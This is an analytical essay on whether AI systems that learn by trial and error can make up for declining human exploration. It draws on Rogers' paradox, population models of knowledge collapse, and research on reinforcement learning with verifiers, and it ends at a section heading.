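# Whether AI systems' own experimentation can replace independent human exploration

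## The claim and the terms it depends on

Generative AI systems now answer many questions that people used to settle by trying something, asking around or working the problem through. Some researchers worry that each time someone takes an answer from an AI system, people may find out one fewer thing for themselves. The systems in turn learn from what people find out and write down. One optimistic reply is that AI systems have begun to find things out for themselves, through trial and error, automated experiments and research that they largely run, so people can explore less without much loss.

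Suppose all the cooks in a town start asking the same assistant for recipes. Dinner gets better in most houses, but hardly any of the cooks still experiment. They used to try things such as an unfamiliar bean, half the yeast, or a longer soak. Most of these trials went badly, but the few good ones spread to other kitchens. When the local mill changes its flour, the assistant still gives the recipe for the old flour, because the cooks who would have worked out a new one and posted it no longer try. The optimistic reply is, in effect, to give the assistant a test kitchen where it can run its own trials.

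Some evidence supports the worry, but not enough to support its more alarming versions. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) examines Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and finds signs that generative AI is displacing the shared production of knowledge in particular, rather than online participation in general. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of the wider argument, finds that several independent studies partially support it but none establishes a collapse across a whole society.

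### Individual and social learning

The vocabulary for this dispute comes from the study of cultural evolution. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, distinguished individual learning, which is learning directly from the environment, from social learning, which is learning from others. Rogers illustrated the distinction with the diet of rats. A rat that meets an unfamiliar food can eat some and wait. If it falls ill, it does well to avoid that food, and if not, it can add the food to its diet. This experimentation has helped rats spread over much of the world, though it occasionally poisons them. A rat that eats only what an elder eats is poisoned less often, but it never discovers a food that its elders did not know.

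Rogers then imagined a species in which both habits compete in a world that keeps changing. Exploring brings the same benefit however many others do it. Copying is very beneficial while copiers are rare, because nearly everyone they might copy has looked at the world recently, so copying spreads. Copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. Copying stops spreading when it is only as beneficial as exploring. Because the benefit of exploring hasn't changed, the population then does no better than it would have if copying had never appeared, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

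Rogers concluded that if culture does raise people's success, some feature missing from the model must be responsible, not that human culture is useless. One candidate is checking, since a learner who copies, tests the copy and explores only when it fails does better than one who only copies or only explores. The paradox also concerns only copies that go stale because the world changes, like a recipe for flour that the mill no longer makes. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, separates these from copies that lose something in transmission, like a recipe that somebody wrote down without the salt. The second kind can occur even if the world stays the same. In Le's model of people and AI, somebody has to keep doing the work of finding things out in either case, and the AI's accuracy settles at the level where asking it benefits people no more than finding out for themselves.

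In Rogers' model, copiers suffer because their sources have stopped exploring. The optimistic reply is that people could copy from an AI system that does explore, and so get fresh information however few people explore themselves. That would weaken the mechanism behind the paradox, but it depends on whether the AI explores at all and, if so, how well.

### What kind of learner a language model is

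A language model starts out as an extreme social learner. In its first stage of training, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing, so what it picks up about the world comes from other people's experience. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) therefore treats such a model as a learner that copies from the whole population at once. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) classes these models with writing, print and libraries as "cultural technologies" that pass on what people already know, and contrasts this transmission with truth-seeking, in which evidence from the world can overturn a belief.

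The two are hard to tell apart from outside. As Yiu and colleagues point out, a pupil may answer an exam question correctly by remembering the lesson, or through an understanding that would carry over to a new problem. A correct answer from an AI system is ambiguous in the same way, so a useful answer is weak evidence that the system explored.

An AI would be an individual learner if it had contact with something that can prove it wrong and that is not just another opinion. Collins and colleagues suggest self-play (improving by playing games against itself), running code against a compiler, and taking physical action. They also mention searching the web and learning from other AI models, but these fit less well. A web search mostly returns what other people or models wrote, and a model that learns from another model's output is still copying, even though no human produced the data. Learning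 from non-human data is therefore not always individual learning, though it seems to me that much of the optimism about such data depends on assuming it is.

The case for AI exploration depends on the stricter kind of contact. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) imagine an agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People corrected such errors through hypotheses, experiments and observation, and Silver and Sutton warn that an agent without that loop becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Their example of a system with the loop is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. AlphaProof therefore learned socially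 and then individually, and many current systems also combine the two.

Individual learning is not always independent. *RAG Collapse* (2026) describes a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of films and then writes an article on the best movie of all time without further help. AI-text detectors would pass the article, but its substance is the model's answer. Twenty such articles look like twenty opinions but contain roughly one. Writers who all relied on Google's top results had the same problem, but producing derivative text now takes much less work. Independent exploration is individual learning in which neither the choice of what to try nor the errors come from a source that others also copy. This condition applies to machines too. A thousand copies of one model, each running real experiments, are learning individually, but if they share the same biases about what to try, they will tend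 to miss the same things.

### Three jobs inside exploration

Exploring involves proposing what to try, carrying out the trial and judging the result. A cook who throws an unknown bean into the pot does all three within an hour, which may be why they are easy to mistake for a single task. An AI system can take over any one of them without the others. An AI assistant might propose a dish that a cook makes and a family judges. A scientist might choose the question and let a program operate the telescope or robotic arm.

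The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, shows that humans and AI can share the work of research. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced it on 20 November 2026. In his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and the AI model Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so both contributed ideas. Testing the proof meant writing it out in roughly 17 million lines of code so that a computer program could check each step.

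Judging results also requires someone to choose a standard first. Much of the optimism rests on reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which a system learns to maximise a reward. The person training the system sets that reward, as Fortune (2026) explains in a report on the start-up Ineffable Intelligence. A machine may therefore score a million trials unsupervised and still be applying a standard that a person chose.

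### What settles an answer

How much of the judging a machine can do depends on the question's ground truth, meaning whatever finally settles whether an answer is right.

A formal checker can settle some questions. Alpöge wrote the Riemann proof in Lean, a language and program for checking proofs. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results. This is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Lean community's blog soon expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

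Reasoning alone can't settle other questions, such as whether a newly designed protein binds to its target, so they require physical experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that laboratory tests of proteins designed by the models found evidence of binding across five targets. Laboratory tests are slower and more expensive than running a proof checker, but their results don't depend on anyone's feelings.

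People answer a third kind of question by reporting their own experience. Silver and Sutton's examples are whether a user found a cake tasty, how tired exercise left them and how much a headache hurts. An oven thermometer can show that the cake is cooked, but someone has to eat it to find out whether it tastes good.

People settle other questions, if at all, by considered judgment. For example, they reach a view on the best film of all time by watching many films, comparing them, arguing and sometimes changing their minds. A viewer's report of having enjoyed a film does not decide the question. Some philosophers would add that even careful judges can be wrong about such questions, but that does not give us an instrument for checking their judgments.

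Questions that depend on people's reports or considered judgment are human-grounded, meaning that their ground truth lies in people's responses, experiences or judgments. The boundary between these and other questions is not sharp. Yates notes that even when the Riemann proof is formally checked, human experts must still confirm that the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians had in mind. Silver and Sutton include hunger, pleasure and pain alongside speed, power and energy consumption in their list of signals from which an AI could learn, and they say that people can be part of its environment. An AI that "learns from experience" may therefore be learning from an instrument or from a person's headache, so we can't tell from the phrase alone how far it can do without people.

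### Three strengths of the claim

The optimistic reply has several versions, which need very different evidence. The most modest is that AI adds to human exploration. A single finding would establish this if the system did not simply retrieve it from what people had written and the relevant ground truth confirmed it. A critic would have to show that the answer was already in the training text, or that the human partner made the discovery. The Riemann proof looks like a strong case even though Alpöge steered the search, because AI can add to human exploration while a human takes part.

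A stronger version of the claim is that AI makes up for a decline in human exploration. A list of discoveries cannot show this, because a discovery in one area, such as a theorem about prime numbers, does not replace lost exploration in another, such as how to bake the town's bread. One would need to know how much exploring people have given up, on which questions, and whether AI systems now explore those same questions and get the results to the people who need them.

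Human exploration is hard to measure, because a programmer who no longer posts on Stack Overflow may still be solving new problems and keeping the solutions private. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* cites workplace studies in which AI helped customer-support staff resolve issues faster and professionals write better and more quickly. Those private gains don't show how AI affects shared knowledge, but some of the freed effort may go into new exploration. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* proposes that human contributions fall most steeply where plentiful training data makes AI most effective. The decline might matter less where AI is already good, but people wrote that training data, and AI's advantage may not last if the subject changes.

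The strongest version of the claim is that AI makes human exploration dispensable. Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver founded in London, comes closest to it by aiming to build a "superlearner" that discovers "all knowledge from its own experience" without relying on human data. That aim concerns what a machine needs in order to learn, and concluding that a society can stop exploring takes a further step. Evidence for that step would have to cover every kind of ground truth and hold up as the world and the people in it change. One important class of questions that people must still explore for themselves would be enough to refute the claim.

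Much then depends on what people would still do. Suppose the assistant in the town proposes every dish, a robot cooks it, and the townspeople only say whether they liked it. They still supply the ground truth, but they no longer choose what to try. Their ratings cover only what the robot served, so if it never serves the unfamiliar bean, no rating will show that the town would have loved it. The town can therefore lose something of value even though every dish still has to please them.

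## What population models say when the AI learns for itself

Whether a town does better with an assistant that runs its own trials depends partly on what the townspeople do once they can copy it. Researchers can trace these chains of reactions with population models, which use equations or simulated agents that follow a few simple rules. Collins and colleagues rebuilt Rogers' imagined species as a computer simulation and added an AI system that every individual can consult.

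The simulated world has 1,000 agents, and one behaviour is best at any moment. At each step, the world has a 1 in 100 chance of changing, which makes everyone's behaviour out of date. An agent that explores finds the best behaviour with a probability of 0.66, but exploring carries a penalty of 0.05, so its overall success rate is 0.95 × 0.66 = 0.627. An agent with the best behaviour survives each step with a probability of 0.93, and any other agent with a probability of 0.85. Survivors' offspring replace the agents that died and usually inherit their parent's habit of exploring or copying.

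Collins and colleagues score the population by the share of agents that have the right behaviour, averaged over the last 50,000 of 200,000 steps. When every agent explores, the score is about 0.58 (0.627 × 0.93), which is the baseline that any kind of copying has to exceed.

### An AI that copies the population

The first AI they add is a pure social learner. After each step, its chance of giving the right answer is updated to the share of agents that currently have the right behaviour, and agents can ask it without penalty. In the long run the population still scores 0.58. Making the AI more attractive by comparison, by making copying other agents harder or increasing the penalty for it, doesn't change the score. Withholding the AI whenever exploring is the better choice doesn't change it either, although agents then rely on the AI much less.

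The mechanism is the same as in Rogers' paradox. Each person who starts asking the AI instead of exploring leaves one fewer explorer contributing to the average that the AI copies, so its answers get worse until asking it is no better than exploring.

Collins and colleagues published a journal version in 2026. According to Le, its central result is still that the paradox holds even when the AI tracks the population's average, but not when people can discard a failed answer and explore instead.

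The exact tie with the baseline also depends on exploration costing everyone the same. In Le's own model, where exploring costs 0.3 on average, people get a payoff of 0.70 with or without an AI. When Le spreads the costs evenly between 0 and 0.6, the average payoff with the AI rises to 0.84, and the gains go to the people who find exploring hardest. An AI that only copies can therefore leave many people better off, as long as some people keep exploring.

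### An AI that explores

In another variant, Collins and colleagues let the AI learn about the world directly. On each turn, it either copied the population's average or explored, and the researchers varied how many resources exploration took and how often it succeeded. When exploration took few resources and usually succeeded, the population's score rose substantially, whether or not people checked the AI's answers before adopting them. When exploration took few resources but was often wrong, the score fell unless people checked.

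An AI that explores poorly does more harm when exploration takes few resources, because it explores more often. When exploration takes many, the AI mostly goes back to copying people and passes on what they already know. A bad source can do lasting damage even though agents that copy it die more often and leave fewer offspring, probably in part because selection in this model is weak. The right behaviour raises survival only from 0.85 to 0.93, and a few offspring switch habits at random, so some agents are always copying the poor source.

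Suppose the AI has the same penalty for learning as a person but succeeds 90 percent of the time. Its overall success rate is then 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, compared with 0.627 for a person. If everyone copied the AI, the population would score about 0.80, calculated the same way as the baseline of 0.58.

This result supports the optimistic reply, but it follows almost directly from the assumptions, because a free source that is right more often than you are is worth copying. The simulation shows what a reliable AI explorer would do for a population, but Collins and colleagues choose how reliable the explorer is.

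### Who keeps the AI exploring

Rogers' paradox is weaker here because the AI doesn't stop exploring when others copy it. In Rogers' model, explorers and copiers come from the same population, so each individual that starts copying stops exploring. An AI system can run the same experiments however many people use the results.

Le's equations give a rough estimate of how much AI exploration this would take. Le assumes that each new AI model learns from what people write, plus some text written by earlier models. If each fact has a 5 percent chance of changing from one model to the next, and the cost of finding out is 0.3, then about 12 percent of the training text must state freshly found answers for the AI to stay worth asking. In Le's model, people have to supply all of it. The model can be extended so that the AI's own correct findings make up 20 percent of the text. By the same equation,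 the AI's accuracy would then be 79 percent without any human explorers, above the 70 percent at which people would be indifferent between asking the AI and finding out for themselves.

That calculation assumes that the AI's findings are always right and that they concern the same facts people ask about. Meeting both assumptions takes computing, laboratory time and staff. Someone has to pay for these, but no agent in Collins and colleagues' simulation decides whether to do so. Outside the simulation, AI exploration depends on what the systems' builders are paid to explore.

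Copying might even increase exploration here, rather than reduce it as in Rogers' species, because more users bring in more revenue, which can pay for more experiments. But that revenue will tend to go to questions that many customers or a few rich ones have. How one town's new flour behaves may go untested because nobody will pay to find out, even if a drug company pays for a search through millions of molecules.

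The paradox could also return among the companies that build AI. A company can train its model on the output of a rival's model, which Le counts as social learning, and so get much of what the rival found without paying to find it. If copying is cheap enough, each company has a reason to let the others explore. Patents, secrecy and a head start may protect the explorer's profit, but secrecy also keeps the discovery from everyone else. Neither Le nor Collins and colleagues model this competition, so how much it would reduce exploration is an open question.

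### Shared errors and lost variety

An average success rate doesn't show whether people are wrong at the same time. The illustrative AI is right 85.5 percent of the time. If everyone adopts its answer without checking, the whole population is wrong together in the other 14.5 percent of steps.

Suppose that 1,000 people explore independently, each with a success rate of 0.627. On average 373 of them are wrong, compared with an average of 145 if they all copy the AI. But at least one explorer almost always has the right answer, because the chance that they all fail in the same step is 0.373 to the power of 1,000, a number with more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. Even ten such explorers would all fail only about once in 19,000 steps.

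The value of one baker's successful recipe depends on whether the other bakers can recognise it. If her loaf has risen and the failed ones are visibly flat, the whole town can switch to her recipe by the next morning. If nobody can tell which loaf is better, her recipe helps only her own household, and the town does better relying on the AI, whose average result is higher.

Sometimes people can pool independent answers without knowing who is right. Condorcet's theorem shows that if many voters independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is almost certain to be correct. A thousand such voters, each right 62.7 percent of the time, would easily beat an AI that is right 85.5 percent of the time. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* points out that this advantage depends on people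 forming their opinions independently, and that copying undermines this independence.

Real people don't meet this ideal either, because they share textbooks and prejudices. AI exploration can also come from several systems. Three AI systems that are each right 85.5 percent of the time and make independent errors would all be wrong together in only 0.3 percent of steps. Researchers would have to measure whether different systems' errors are independent, and running more copies of the same system would not help much. *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* (2026) counts a discovery once in its model of shared knowledge, however many agents make it. Adding agents may therefore add little if they all pursue the same questions.

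Shared errors are more dangerous if people can no longer explore when they need to. In a further simulation by Collins and colleagues, each time an agent learned from the AI, the agent's own success rate at exploring fell by a tenth, so after seven such lessons it explored less than half as well as before. The population settled at a lower score than it reached without this loss of skill, even though agents could explore whenever the AI's answer failed. When agents could also copy other people, which carried a larger penalty but no loss of skill, they gradually moved away from the AI and the score stayed high. The AI in that simulation also learned from the population, so its quality fell along with theirs. An AI that explored for itself would avoid that decline in its own quality, but its users would be just as unpractised when it was wrong.

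Variety also helps a population progress beyond what anyone knows yet. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which each learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few happen to do better than the person they copied, and the next generation copies them. In the model, AI is assumed to make the typical copy better and all copies more alike. In the main comparison, people who let the AI do most of the work make half the usual error and show half the usual spread. People who use it for advice cut the error by a fifth and the spread by only a twentieth. The first group leads at first, but the second overtakes it after 18 generations because it produces more of the rare learners who surpass the person they copied.

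The model assumes the loss of spread, so the simulation can't be evidence that AI causes it. Zhong and colleagues also don't model individual learning separately, and they suggest that systems trained by reinforcement learning on well-defined problems may help people reach the best solution faster. An AI that tried things no person had tried would add to the spread. The model is still useful as a warning that a population can look better for many generations while it uses up the variety it will need later.

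### Public knowledge without human effort

In Collins and colleagues' model, each agent has either the right behaviour or a wrong one. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) instead models a stock of public knowledge that people build up and that loses value as the world changes. It distinguishes between AI advising a person about their own situation and AI discovering something new for everybody.

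In this model, a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case, just as a doctor needs to understand both how a disease works and what is happening in this patient. When people put effort into learning about their own case, they add a little to what everyone knows as a by-product. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug benefits mainly from fixing it, but also publishes a write-up that mostly helps strangers. If an AI fixes the bug, the programmer saves the effort and never publishes the write-up.

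The stock of public knowledge is a precision, written X, which is 1 divided by the variance of the community's best estimate of the general facts. A higher X means a sharper estimate. Each period X changes according to this equation:

1 / X(next period) = 1 / (X + H + τ_syn) + Σ²

H is the precision that human effort adds during the period, and τ_syn is the precision that AI-generated discovery ("synthetic data" in the paper) adds. The facts then drift at random, which adds a variance of Σ² to the estimate. Even a community that had perfect knowledge today would have that much uncertainty tomorrow, so X can never exceed 1/Σ².

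The accuracy of the AI's personal advice does not appear in the equation because its effect comes through H. More accurate advice gives people less reason to make their own effort, while public knowledge gives them more, since someone who understands investing in general gets more out of studying their own finances.

If AI discovers nothing, τ_syn is zero and public knowledge depends entirely on human effort. As personal advice from AI becomes extremely accurate, that effort vanishes and public knowledge disappears. The advice then becomes useless too, because in this model nobody can apply it without general knowledge. The decline can be sudden if a 1 percent fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by more than 4 percent. Beyond some level of AI accuracy, public knowledge then falls to zero from any starting level. A response of more than 4 percent is steep, and the authors note that compulsory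 training, as in medicine, makes effort less sensitive to its reward.

When τ_syn is above zero, AI discovery rules out the worst outcome, in which public knowledge settles at zero, because the AI keeps adding to that knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that more AI discovery raises the levels at which both public knowledge and human effort can settle, and that more accurate personal advice lowers them. In their model, then, the AI's advice leads people to explore less, while its discoveries give them a reason to explore more, though the same product may both advise and discover.

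The theorem gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The size is easiest to see in the limiting case where people make no effort at all. Setting H to zero and letting X stay the same from one period to the next gives

X(X + τ_syn) = τ_syn / Σ²

With Σ² = 0.1 as an illustration, the ceiling on X is 10. In the last column, an estimate is successful if it falls within one unit of the truth, which is the model's own test.

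| Precision AI discovery adds each period (τ_syn) | Public knowledge in the long run (X) | Chance that a general estimate is close enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 2.70 | 90% |
| 10 | 6.18 | 98.7% |
| 100 | 9.16 | 99.8% |

Returns diminish quickly. Reaching half the ceiling takes a τ_syn of 5, while reaching nine tenths of it takes 81. Whether the remaining gain matters depends on how close an estimate needs to be. With the generous margin in the table, people are right about general facts nine times in ten even with the weakest of the three AI explorers. The same shortfall in X would be much more serious for a task that needed a tighter estimate.

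H and τ_syn enter the equation in the same way, so AI discovery makes up for a decline in human exploration exactly when it adds at least as much extra precision as people have stopped adding. Suppose people used to add 10 and then stop altogether. If the AI adds 1 both before and after they stop, public knowledge falls from 6.34 to 2.70. If the AI adds 100 throughout, public knowledge falls only slightly, from 9.23 to 9.16.

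*Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary from MIT's Stone Center, warns that public knowledge will still erode unless AI's contributions are very strong. This fits the equation, but the erosion can range from trivial to ruinous. The summary also discusses temporarily banning AI that gives personal advice, then permanently capping its accuracy. The case for such a policy is much weaker where τ_syn is large.

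So in the model, whether AI can replace human exploration depends on τ_syn, which has to be measured and will differ between domains. Acemoglu and colleagues expect real novelty from AI where a machine can check the results, as in games, the search for algorithms and formal proof. Where checking is slow or expensive, they expect AI-generated material to become self-referential. They don't estimate τ_syn for any domain.

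Even a good estimate of τ_syn could mislead, because the equation assumes that each period's discoveries have new, independent errors. Such errors average out over time, but an error that the AI makes every time does not. If all its findings were off by the same hidden amount, more of them would make the community more confident without bringing it any closer to the truth. The community would need an independent source to expose the mistake, and human explorers could still provide one when their contribution to X looks negligible.

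### What the models leave out

Small changes to the model have often made Rogers' paradox disappear. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* presents the paradox as an example of what happens when simulated agents are too simple, and many researchers have since found modifications that make social learning beneficial. Results from the versions with AI may be just as sensitive to the model's details, so they deserve the same caution whether they are pessimistic or optimistic.

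Collins and colleagues' simulation and the Acemoglu model both simplify exploration by leaving out the choice of what to try. Exploration in both is a quantity with a level of accuracy, so nobody picks a question or can overlook a promising one. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) describes a richer set-up, in which each simulated scientist makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. In rounds when they aren't copying a better neighbour, the scientists either explore or ask an AI tool, which gives recommendations only about the computational decisions. Each query uses up a round that could have gone to independent exploration, and the remaining decisions get no help from the tool. A single figure for the success of AI exploration wouldn't show which decisions the tool leaves out.

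The models also assume that AI doesn't affect how fast the environment changes, though Collins and colleagues acknowledge that it might. If a new tool leads businesses to change their methods every month, it may produce new knowledge while making older knowledge obsolete. In the Acemoglu equation, that would raise both τ_syn and Σ², and the net effect could be positive or negative.

The most important omission in Collins and colleagues' model is questions whose answers depend on who is asking. The model has one best behaviour for everybody, and they warn that a single average score hides differences between people and cultures. An AI that found the best bread for most of the town would score well in such a model even if a tenth of the residents couldn't stand it.

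The Acemoglu model gives each person their own situation, which can include even their tolerance for financial risk. It represents that situation as a number that already exists, and the AI receives a more or less accurate reading of it. The model doesn't specify where the reading comes from, but in practice the AI would have to get it by asking the person or watching what they do. AI discovery, as the model defines it, adds only to general knowledge, not to knowledge of a person's particular situation.

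The equations are also in tension with how Acemoglu and colleagues describe learning. Their introduction observes that people come to recognise their needs and form their preferences by studying finance. In the equations, the preference exists before the person makes any effort, so an AI that infers it correctly saves them some work. If people partly form their preferences by exploring, an AI that spares them the exploration may have no definite preference to infer. For example, someone who has never watched their savings fall by a third may not yet have a settled tolerance for risk.

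## How AI systems learn by trial and error, and whether this finds anything new

In the population models, the modeller chooses how much AI systems discover. How much they actually discover depends on what they learn from their own trials, and on whether any of it goes beyond what people have already written.

### The case for grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton expect data from such trials to eventually far exceed the human text that machines learn from. In mathematics, coding and science, they write, developers have already used most of the text that could improve a strong model, or soon will. More human text wouldn't be enough, because it can't contain proofs that nobody has found yet. A system that makes its own data by trial and error can attempt harder tasks as it improves, and learn from those attempts.

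Developers often train a model by asking experts to rate its answers before anyone has acted on them. If an expert wrongly thinks an experiment the model proposes is pointless, the model gets a low score, and training steers it away from an idea that was better than the expert's own. Silver and Sutton call the result an impenetrable ceiling. They propose using grounded rewards, which score an answer by what happens when someone acts on it. For example, a recipe for a material would be scored by the material's measured strength rather than by an engineer's opinion of the recipe. That score can be right even if nobody understands why the material is strong.

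People would still set the goals. If a user asks for help getting fitter, the system might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, then adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied. A little human feedback could direct a great deal of learning that the system does on its own.

This is a good argument about judging ideas, although a grounded reward can have human limits built in. Exam results, for example, are on Silver and Sutton's list but measure only what the examiners thought to ask. The argument is weaker about proposing ideas, because a reward can favor a better idea only after the system has tried it. It is much less obvious that a language model will try ideas unlike those it learned from people.

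### The loop, step by step

Developers mostly run this kind of training on questions that have a verifier, a program that checks answers. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the loop, in which the model writes several answers to a question. The answers differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A training step then adjusts the model to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and the loop repeats with another question.

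Many developers score each attempt relative to the others in its group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula, which apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero is

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an algebra problem and gets two right. If a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt then scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

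The developers choose a step size, which affects how far the model then moves. A simplified model might know just two ways of tackling the problem, one right and one wrong, and pick the right one 25 percent of the time. With a step size of 1, this round of training raises that to 34 percent. If later groups contain right answers in proportion to the model's current chance of picking the right method, three more rounds raise it to 45, 58 and then 69 percent, and no one has shown the model a solution at any point.

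| Correct attempts out of 8 | Score of each correct attempt | Score of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

A success is reinforced most strongly when it is the only one in its group, so the model can learn from a lucky find. But when all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will fail all eight 92 percent of the time. If it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, it needs about 12,500 groups of eight, on average, to get its first success. As Cai and colleagues point out, the model learns least from the problems just beyond its reach, which are the ones it most needs to learn from.

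### From Go to mathematics

Under ideal conditions, the loop needs no human examples. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It was given no human games, only the rules, which determined who won. Self-play also avoids the problem of groups of attempts that all fail, because a player facing an equal wins about half the time, however weak both are. Silver and Sutton credit a closely related program, AlphaZero, with fundamentally new strategies in chess and Go, which have changed how people play.

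Trial and error can therefore produce knowledge that no human had. But Go is unusually well suited to it, because a computer can play out any game exactly and with very little computation. Silver and Sutton concede that programs of this kind never moved from simulators, with one precise reward, to open-ended problems in the real world.

AlphaProof applied the method to mathematics, with the proof checker Lean serving as the rules. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an AlphaZero-inspired system. Theorem proving offers no equally weak opponent to practise against, so AlphaProof needed a large stock of exercises, including some easy enough to start with. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper, another AI system turned about a million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements.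 Mistranslations did less harm than one might expect, because Lean can check a proof of a garbled problem just as well as a proof of the intended one. People had written the million original problems, as well as the hundred thousand or so proofs that AlphaProof saw at the start.

AlphaProof and a geometry program solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that Google DeepMind (2024) reported as equal to a silver medal. The problems were new to the programs, but their setters already knew the answers, so the result shows skill at finding proofs but is not yet a discovery. According to Nature Asia, Hubert and colleagues acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

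*Absolute Zero* (2025) also does without human exercises. A language model writes small programs with inputs for them, and a computer runs each program to check that it works and always gives the same output. The model then practises on puzzles made from the programs, such as predicting an output, working back from an output to an input, or reconstructing a program from examples of its behaviour. The "zero" refers only to the training tasks, since the model had already learned from human text and people chose the kinds of puzzle.

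### New abilities or sharper old ones

AlphaGo Zero can only have learned its strategies from its own games. With a language model it is harder to tell, because a solution that turns up after reinforcement learning may have been in the model's repertoire all along. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested for this by giving the base model, meaning the model as it was before reinforcement learning, many more tries. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

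pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. At k = 256 it comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all.

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 25 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time. After training, it solves the first 70 percent of the time and never solves the second. Its average accuracy has risen from 13.5 to 35 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

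Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) solved about 9 percent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. Lucky guessing explains little of the base model's success, since Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them.

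They also tried distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model. This widened the range of problems the model could solve. So in these experiments, the model gained new abilities by copying a better-informed source but not through its own trials. For the optimistic reply to be right, roughly the opposite would have to be true.

Other researchers soon got different results. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that a trained 24-billion-parameter model stayed 13 to 30 percentage points ahead of its base version as k rose to 128. ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, attributes the earlier results to training that was too short. After many more steps on a wider mix of tasks, a small model solved problems that its base version never solved. Cai and colleagues also count longer, carefully controlled training as evidence for the optimistic view.

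In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to it at various points along the way. Applied directly, reinforcement learning raised both accuracy and pass@32 (the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts) on school mathematics problems. When the model had first been trained on a worked solution to each problem, reinforcement learning still raised accuracy but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues attribute the drop to this earlier training, and suggest that a model that has seen the solutions refines them and stops looking for others.

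This can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also left out the worked solutions in their mathematics experiments and still saw the range narrow. They allowed many more attempts, and the base model often caught up only after tens or hundreds of tries, so a test that stops at 32 might miss this.

Training at a larger scale doesn't settle the dispute either, but it suggests that both sides have seen part of the same process. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning on a model with a trillion parameters and tracked pass@1024, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. It rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. They describe this as discovery followed by sharpening, and conclude that what a model learned from text sets a "rigid upper bound" on what trial and error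 can add. That conclusion seems too strong, because they also name the difficulty of the practice problems and the permitted length of the reasoning as limits, and either could contribute to a plateau.

### Why the first success matters

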